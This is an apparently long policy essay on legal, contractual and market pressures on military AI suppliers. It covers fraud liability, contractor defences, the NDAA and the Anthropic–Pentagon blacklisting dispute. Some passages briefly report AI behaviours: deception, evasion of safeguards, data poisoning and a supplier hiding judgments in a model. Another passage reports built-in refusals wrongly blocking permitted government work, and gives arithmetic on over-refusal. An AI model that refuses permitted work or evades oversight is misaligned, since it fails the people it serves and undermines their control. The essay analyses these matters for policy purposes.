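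These are small sums for large companies. The $8.4 million was less than an hour's revenue for RTX, Raytheon's parent. But in October 2024 Raytheon had agreed to pay $428 million, about fifty times as much, under the same law for giving the Pentagon false cost data. The government can calculate fairly precisely how much it overpaid because of false cost data, but it is much harder to say how much less a missile-design contract was worth because the contractor's network was badly protected. Missing AI tests would raise the same difficulty.

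Secrecy is a further obstacle. In 1996 Nira Schwartz, an engineer who had worked at the defence company TRW, sued under the Act, alleging that TRW had overstated how well its missile-defence software could tell warheads from decoys. The government eventually argued that the case would expose state secrets, and a court dismissed it in 2003 without deciding whether her allegations were true. A whistleblower who made similar allegations about targeting software could easily face the same response.

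### Writing a term that a court can enforce

A promise of "appropriate care" is too vague to prove false. A contract could make a principle about testing enforceable by requiring the supplier to run every new version of its software on 3,000 scenes chosen by the buyer and report each civilian vehicle that the software flags as military. A named executive would certify with each invoice that the supplier had run the tests and reported all the results. The supplier would also have to keep the raw data so investigators could check the certificate years later.

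A certificate that states what the supplier did and found is better than one that calls the software "safe" or "responsible". An honest company can sign the first without hesitation, but its lawyers may reasonably refuse to let it sign the second. The certificate can also cover unexpected model behaviour. A bill in the U.S. Congress lists "materially concerning model behavior", including deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. A contract could borrow that list and require the supplier to certify that it has told the buyer about every instance it knows of.

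The false statement must also be material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about unqualified staff at a mental health clinic, the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. If the government regularly pays in full despite knowing that suppliers are breaking the requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material.

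This gives the Pentagon's waivers another drawback. If its Barrier Removal Board often excuses suppliers from testing, a supplier that later lies about its tests can argue that they never mattered to the Pentagon. Purchasing officers who want to keep the threat of a fraud case have to refuse or reduce payment when they learn of a breach, or at least record why they made an exception.

Even a well-written contract term enforces honesty more than it enforces the norm, because a supplier that skipped the tests has not deceived the buyer if it admits this and the buyer pays anyway.

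### When software misidentifies civilians

Suppose the vehicle-finding software from the previous section flags a lorry carrying a family, an officer approves the strike, and the survivors sue the American supplier for negligent design. The supplier would probably invoke the government contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

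The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers known to it but not to the government. The Court reasoned that juries would otherwise second-guess the government's choices about military equipment, and that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits back to the government.

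Approval is the hardest of these to apply to AI. Army officers can study a drawing of a hatch, but nobody approves each association that a neural network has learned. If the Army specified only that the software should flag no more than 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, the family could argue that the Army never considered the flaw that made the software mistake this lorry for a rocket launcher. The supplier could answer that the Army accepted the 5 per cent knowing that some of those vehicles would have people in them. This answer is stronger the more thoroughly the Army tested the software. It is weaker for a general model that the developer designed before the Army wrote any specification.

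A single mistake would not show that the software failed to conform, because the specification allows for some. The supplier would lose the defence if an unapproved update had raised the error rate to 8 per cent, or if its engineers knew that errors tripled at dusk and did not tell the Army. But a supplier that never tests at dusk has nothing to warn about, so the defence encourages it to share what it knows while, unfortunately, discouraging it from finding out more. A contract can address this by requiring dusk tests.

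In April 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed the legal protection for contractors in war zones in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan carried out a suicide bombing that killed five people. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had not supervised him as its contract required. A lower court dismissed a wounded soldier's suit because it arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that *Boyle* protects a contractor only if the government directed the conduct at issue. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), courts will now look at the specific conduct instead of applying a blanket rule. A supplier that skipped required tests should therefore find it harder to avoid liability by arguing that its software was used in a war.

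The family in the lorry would still have a poor chance of winning damages. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system, and in 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States*. *Hencely* weakens the argument that combat alone protects a manufacturer. But the Court also said that the law protects the military's own combat decisions, and an officer's approval of a strike is such a decision. The software's records may also be classified. For now, the threat of damages gives a supplier more reason to protect American soldiers than foreign civilians.

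### What US statutes require

As of December 2026, US statutes on military AI mainly require the Pentagon to write policies and inform Congress. Most are in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) review the fiscal 2026 Act in *The NDAA*.

Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 30 days if it waives Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons. The notice must give the reason for the waiver and its expected length, and must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Earlier Acts require the Pentagon to brief Congress whenever the directive changes and to report annually until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and fields. These requirements don't stop the Pentagon from changing the directive, and in June 2026 the White House ordered it to do so within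 90 days.

Section 1533 requires a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, which must cover compliance with ethical principles. Assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. Congress set no minimum level of performance. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that this threshold leaves out powerful systems with few users. A targeting tool used by 40 analysts would be an example. Section 1535 requires a committee of senior officials to report by 31 January 2027 on a policy for more advanced AI, including how to keep people in charge of decisions.

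Section 1513 poses the greatest risk to suppliers. It requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI, covering dangers such as data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from), and to apply them to contractors through its purchasing rules or similar measures. Once such standards are in contracts, a supplier that falsely claims to meet them could face the same kind of fraud case as LOGZONE. However, the section protects the Pentagon's systems from attack and has little to do with whether the software can distinguish civilians from combatants.

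The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to go much further in the Act for fiscal 2027. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the committee's June draft required that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. The weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also banned using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kelly's office (2026) described the draft as writing Directive 3000.09 into law. The House Armed Services Committee's version mostly required the Pentagon to update the directive, though the committee's documents also list a programme for reporting AI incidents.

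Negotiators released a compromise text on 8 December 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). It was still a bill, so the Senate's rules were not yet binding. The draft rules were addressed to the Pentagon, which would have had to pass them on to suppliers through contracts.

Congress can be much tougher on companies. The 2026 Act bans some foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed restricting shareholder payouts by contractors that fail to file an investment plan. Like Tillipman, Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide which military uses of AI are acceptable. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has suggested that the free market and talks with industry can deal with any harms.

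### Why arms makers take export rules seriously

Arms makers employ lawyers and engineers to check who may receive a component, a drawing or an email, because US export law makes mistakes expensive. The State Department can impose a civil penalty without proving that a company meant to break the rules, a standard known as strict liability. The maximum is more than $1.2 million per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful.

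Strict liability could encourage companies to hide violations, so the State Department treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce the penalty. In February 2024, Boeing agreed to pay $51 million over 199 alleged violations, including downloads of controlled technical data by employees in China. That August, RTX agreed to pay $200 million over 750 alleged violations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed all of the alleged violations. The State Department suspended about half of each penalty on condition that the company spent the money on compliance. It also required each company to appoint an outside compliance officer for at least two years and pay for outside audits.

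Hundreds of violations at two of the world's largest arms makers show that a large compliance department does not guarantee compliance. Still, the companies found and reported the violations, and most buyers of military AI cannot expect that from their suppliers. Much of this method would work for AI. A ministry could require suppliers to report every serious failure within a fixed time, reduce the penalty for failures they report themselves, and make them spend part of any penalty on better testing under an outside monitor.

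Two features of export control are harder to copy for military AI. A company needs a licence before each controlled export, unless an exemption applies, so the government can stop a sale without going to court. Refusing to send a missile part abroad also does not weaken the government's own troops, whereas withholding software from a unit in combat would.

### How a fine affects other firms

The best evidence on whether fines work comes from pollution control. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed studies of inspections and penalties, many of them on American and Canadian pulp and paper mills. They concluded that inspections and penalties each reduce violations, both at the plants regulators target and at other plants. In two of these studies, inspections or the threat of them reduced mills' discharges by about 20 and 28 per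 cent.

The economists Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations among a state's paper mills by about two-thirds over the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined but had seen that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Warning letters and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. They later found that fines also led many mills that were already within the limits to cut their discharges further.

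Regulators inspect the worst plants most often, and these studies try to separate that from the effect of inspections with statistical methods, not random assignment. Most also rely on discharges that the mills reported themselves, and the Gujarat experiment showed how false such readings can be. But even if the true effect is only half as large as estimated, it is an argument for punishing some breaches publicly. Other suppliers can learn from a penalty only if they hear about it, as they could with LOGZONE's settlement, because the Justice Department published the name and the amount. A ministry that withholds a payment under a classified contract could likewise publish the company, the type of breach and the penalty without revealing what the system does.

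### Would liability drive good suppliers away?

Many defence officials and companies fear that legal risk will deter the suppliers they most want. A start-up with one product may not survive a lawsuit, even if it wins, and a general AI developer can stick to civilian customers. The remaining companies may be those with the largest legal departments or those willing to accept any terms. The Pentagon's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reported that the number of small businesses in the sector had fallen by more than 40 per cent in a decade. Mergers and other barriers contributed to the fall, so the figure does not measure the effect of liability, but a ministry that wants new suppliers has reason to be careful about imposing it. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

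Liability encourages testing more when the law reliably separates careful suppliers from careless ones. The supplier in the earlier example, which skipped its tests, faced a 12.5 per cent chance of a $20 million penalty, or an expected loss of $2.5 million. If a supplier that runs the tests still has a 2 per cent chance of being penalised by mistake, its expected loss is $400,000, so testing saves it $2.1 million in expected penalties. If a vague rule raises that chance to 10 per cent, its expected loss is $2 million and testing saves it only $500,000. The vague rule therefore does little to encourage testing, and it makes the work less attractive to all suppliers.

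The objection is therefore strong against suing suppliers over "appropriate care" but weak against penalising them for lying about their tests. A government could limit an honest supplier's liability for harm caused by its software in return for outside checks. Congress passed a similar law, the SAFETY Act, in 2002, when companies were reluctant to sell anti-terrorism technology for fear of lawsuits after an attack. The Act limits the liability of sellers whose products the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed and approved, and requires them to carry insurance. A version for military AI could give the same protection to suppliers that pass independent tests and report failures promptly, and withdraw it from any that falsify their results.

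## Suppliers that set limits on military use

A supplier can avoid some liability by ruling out certain uses of its product in advance. Developers of general-purpose AI do this in a usage policy, a set of rules that customers accept along with the model. No state has agreed to these limits, though they can resemble norms on military AI. They may be stricter than the norms states have accepted, match them, or cover different issues.

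In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits go further than the Political Declaration, which does not ban autonomous weapons and does not include a limit on mass surveillance among its ten measures.

Anthropic's reason for limiting autonomous warfare matches the Declaration more closely than the limit itself does. The company argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and the Declaration calls for states to test systems rigorously. A ministry following the Declaration could adopt the same ban for now, but it would lift the ban once a model passed its tests, whereas a company can keep its ban indefinitely.

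### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

A contractual limit is a promise by the customer, and to enforce it the supplier has to detect a breach and respond. A built-in limit does not require this monitoring, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests or added a filter that blocks them.

Judge Rita Lin's August judgment, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and the usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The usage policy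 was therefore a purely contractual limit. If an analyst had broken it, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through press reports, if at all. If p in the supplier's inequality is redefined as the chance that the supplier catches the buyer, rather than the reverse, it is close to zero here.

Built-in limits avoid this problem but can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the fault. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of permitted ones. If 100 requests in a million are forbidden, the filter blocks 99 of them and about 10,000 permitted ones, so almost all the requests it refuses are permitted. This helps to explain the request for "minimal refusal rates" in the OpenAI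 records that The Intercept published in September.

### From agreement to blacklist

Anthropic's two limits were already in force when the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

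In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In a January memo, Hegseth extended this demand to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

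Michael later cited two incidents as reasons to distrust Anthropic. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

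On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

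At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban prevented a company that made boots for the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

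The formal determinations came on 3 March, under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology that federal agencies buy. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

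### A win in California and a loss in Washington

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under the 2018 Act. Lin, a district judge in California, heard the other claims. On 26 March she temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

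In her final judgment, on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. Michael's memo justifying the designation complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that the limits had been in place for two years and that nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk until the dispute became public. She held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, and that section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms.

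The memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Government lawyers offered no evidence for this, and they conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's boycott. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgements into a future model. Lin replied that many software suppliers could tamper with their products, and that the Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it and decides when to install a new one. Tests offer less protection than this suggests, since even 3,000 trials could easily miss a refusal that occurs once in 10,000 requests. But the same is true of every developer's models, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic was a special danger.

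On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk. Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. He added that a dispute about an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. He rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for regulating AI. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

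Much of the decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 Act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without bad intent, so Anthropic's motives did not matter.

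In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The word "otherwise" in the Act supports Henderson's reading, because it suggests that manipulation should resemble the sabotage and malicious functions listed before it. But the Act refers to "any person", while section 3252 refers to "an adversary", which makes the Act easier to apply to a friendly company.

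### Why both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed different government actions under differently worded laws:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
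| Who ruled on it | Lin, in California | The D.C. Circuit, which alone may do so |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in unrelated business. For example, a company that makes boots for the Army could again use Claude to answer emails, but a company that builds targeting software for the Pentagon could not put Claude in that software. The president's government-wide ban would also be unlawful.

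The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, and neither court has to follow the other. Lin and Katsas disagreed about why the government had acted in the same dispute. This may be partly because Lin was also judging a president's insults on social media and a legally indefensible boycott, while Katsas was judging a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major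 cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. The government had also appealed against Lin's March order, and the parties put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so a second appeals court may still hear the dispute.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. The company said it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But its contract allowed all lawful purposes and defined the limits largely by reference to existing law and policy. For example, one clause bars the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

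Such a clause can still be useful if the rules later weaken. OpenAI said the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, including Directive 3000.09, so that later changes would not loosen the limits. A court might read the contract differently, and the company has published only parts of the text.

Many users and some AI workers protested, and in early March OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement. It now bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a further agreement to use the models. The new terms are stricter than the original ones, but the word "intentional" leaves the by-product loophole that Tillipman identified.

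OpenAI also kept some technical safeguards. Its models run in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. The company operates its own safety filters, and some of its staff with security clearances work with the Pentagon. These safeguards could give OpenAI a chance to notice or block a forbidden use, a chance Anthropic did not have with Claude Gov. Amodei, who runs a competitor, called them "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

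The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes technical safeguards legally riskier than a written promise. Judge Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into its model, and a developer that runs its own filters has at least as much control. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's safeguards, so it presumably did not find them unreasonable. If it later decides they are, the majority's reading of "manipulate" would give it a way to exclude OpenAI too.

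Less is known about the other developers' terms. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses for classified work in February, before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Google's classified agreement, as the technology news site The Information described it in April, allows any lawful government purpose. It states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Google must also help to adjust its safety filters if the government asks, so the filters do little to limit government use. "Appropriate" oversight is as hard to check as the Declaration's "appropriate care". The records in The Intercept mostly concern the 2025 deals and contain little about these later terms.

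### Who should decide

The government's case against suppliers' limits goes roughly as follows:

1. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer to the public for the use of force, and companies do not.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from them.
3. Soldiers may die if a tool refuses to work, or if commanders cannot be sure that it will.
4. A supplier should therefore accept every lawful use or stay out of military work.

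Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The claim that a supplier's limits take those decisions away from the Pentagon is weaker when the supplier announces the limits before the contract begins. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's terms in 2025 and was free to choose another model. The claim is much stronger if officers have to phone a company for permission during an operation, as Michael says Anthropic proposed.

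Unpredictable tools can endanger soldiers, which is a serious reason to want predictable ones. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, also accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it. This uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it cannot justify the president's order stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude.

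The argument also relies on the law to rule out unacceptable uses. This works better for deliberate attacks on civilians, which IHL clearly forbids, than for autonomous weapons, on which states have not agreed any specific binding rules.

The case for letting a supplier refuse also has four steps:

1. A developer knows how its model tends to fail.
2. Its current model cannot perform a particular task safely.
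3. A company should not sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail and kill people.
4. It may therefore refuse that use, provided the customer can go elsewhere.

Anthropic told the Pentagon that its proposals came from knowing Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But the Pentagon runs its own tests, using scenarios like those in which it plans to use the model, and may know far more than Anthropic about conditions in the field. Tests can also help to show whether a model can do a task safely, and the answer may change with the next model. A supplier that sets a limit for safety reasons should therefore specify the test a model would have to pass for the limit to be lifted.

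This argument supports the limit on autonomous warfare better than the one on surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem. But its larger objection was that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a more reliable model would make that problem worse. How much surveillance a country should allow is a political judgement, so the government's point about elected leaders is stronger here, though it supports a decision by Congress at least as much as one by the Pentagon.

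Customers also need time to switch suppliers. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove it. A supplier that wants to keep limits should state them before others depend on its model, and should help with the transition if the customer leaves. On the evidence Lin reviewed, Anthropic had stated its limits early enough and had offered to help with the transition.

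Neither argument requires the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. If the Pentagon had simply ended the agreement, the two sides would have had much less to dispute in court.

### The price of refusing

Before February 2026, a developer in Anthropic's position could expect a refusal to cost it the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. Hegseth's boycott put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic estimated that it could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's maximum value. Even a 10 per cent chance of losing $2 billion on top of a $200 million contract would double the expected cost of refusing.

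Anthropic made these estimates for a lawsuit, and the government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave those reports little weight because her March order was already protecting the company by then. Before that order, one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched from Claude to a competitor's model on work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions.

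If the two rulings stand, a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks losing its military business, both directly and through contractors, but should be able to keep its other customers. In practice, it may also lose contractors' non-military business. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a large contractor, banning Claude may be cheaper than proving that no employee used it on a military project.

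Anthropic kept its two limits and won a judgment that will make another boycott of this kind harder to defend. It also still had a product the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and held what it called "productive and constructive" talks with the White House. According to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the NSA had begun to use Mythos, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was still arguing in court that Anthropic was a danger to its supply chain. A developer with an ordinary product could not count on the same treatment.

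Anthropic's refusal did not rule out the uses it objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. The eight companies in May's classified-network deals included OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent, SpaceX. OpenAI and Google took part although some of their employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has used any of the eight companies' models for autonomous attacks or mass surveillance. When a customer can choose among several capable models, one supplier's limit mostly moves the business to its competitors.

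It is harder to tell whether the case has deterred other developers. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before anyone was punished, and Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Some of the eight companies might therefore have signed anyway. But trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and she concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Developers may also have noticed that OpenAI obtained limits without a public dispute by tying them to existing law.

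The government contractor defence rewards a supplier for telling the military about dangers it knows of, but a supplier that has watched Anthropic's case may hesitate to say that its model is unfit for a task the Pentagon wants. If developers learn to keep quiet, ministries will lose useful information. A ministry could reduce this fear by treating a warning that a model is unsafe for a use separately from a refusal to allow that use. It could require every bidder to list the uses for which its model is not yet safe, with the evidence, and it could promise not to penalise bidders for honest entries. Independent testers would decide when to remove a use from the list. The supplier would give up its veto, and the ministry would have to wait for the test results before using the model for anything on the list.

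## Reputation, investors, employees and industry codes

A supplier that satisfies its military customer still has to keep its staff, investors and any civilian customers. Social and market pressure is what a company gains or loses because they, or other companies in its industry, approve or disapprove of its conduct. Customers can leave, investors can sell their shares and engineers can resign, all without an order from a court or ministry.

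This pressure works only if outsiders can see what the supplier did, some of them care, and the supplier depends on those who care.

### Which suppliers have something to lose

Suppose a consumer AI company makes $5 billion a year in profit from the public. If it skips the tests required under a norm, there is a 40 per cent chance that the public finds out, and the company would then lose 1 per cent of that profit. The expected loss is $20 million, nearly seven times the $3 million cost of testing in the earlier hypothetical example. If the work is classified and the chance of exposure is only 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $500,000, which is less than the cost of testing. An arms maker with no civilian customers would lose no consumer profit even if everyone found out.

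| Supplier | What outsiders can see | Who might object | Does the supplier depend on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer AI company | Little, unless staff leak or a court releases contracts | Subscribers, business customers, engineers | Yes |
| Specialist arms maker | Little, though weapon fragments may identify the maker | Campaigners, some banks and funds | Slightly, because governments buy its products |
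| Start-up funded to sell weapons | Its advertising, but rarely its test results | Few of its staff or investors, who chose to join an arms company | Hardly, unless an investor has another business to protect |

In 2025 an investment firm owned by Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek led a €600 million funding round for the German defence company Helsing. Several bands removed their music from Spotify in protest. Helsing kept the investment, and its sales were not at risk from the protest because it does not sell music. The bands also objected to military AI in general, so better testing at Helsing would probably not have satisfied them.

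Reputation gives arms makers a reason to improve only when their audience can tell a careful company from a careless one. Engineers are a supplier's best-informed audience because they can see defects that customers can't. Askell and colleagues note that employees of technology companies care about the social effects of what they build.

### A code without penalties

Companies in the same industry often share a reputation and may agree on a code of conduct to protect it. The US chemical industry did this after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched a code called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for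 members.

The programme had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and reported its own progress. One board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association expelled nobody for breaking the code in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox tested whether the code worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used emissions reported to the government between 1987 and 1996 by 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant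 when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study therefore found no evidence that the code helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox doubted that a programme with few costs and no enforcement could achieve much.

The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the decade, and non-members sped up their reductions after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

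Comparing members with non-members can mislead if companies join a code because they already expect to have trouble cutting pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also point out that the test controlling for fixed differences between plants relied on the few plants whose membership changed. Their finished study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, it used factors, such as the characteristics of a company's other plants, that made the company more likely to join but should not have directly affected pollution at the plant being studied. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year.

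The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. Using a second method, they estimated 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The results for accidents and emissions may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, a code for military AI would also do least to prevent harm to outsiders.

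From 2005 the programme required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical companies across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. But the certificates covered how a company managed safety and pollution, not how much it emitted, so a company could pass without becoming cleaner. A certificate for "responsible AI management" would have the same weakness if nobody tested the software.

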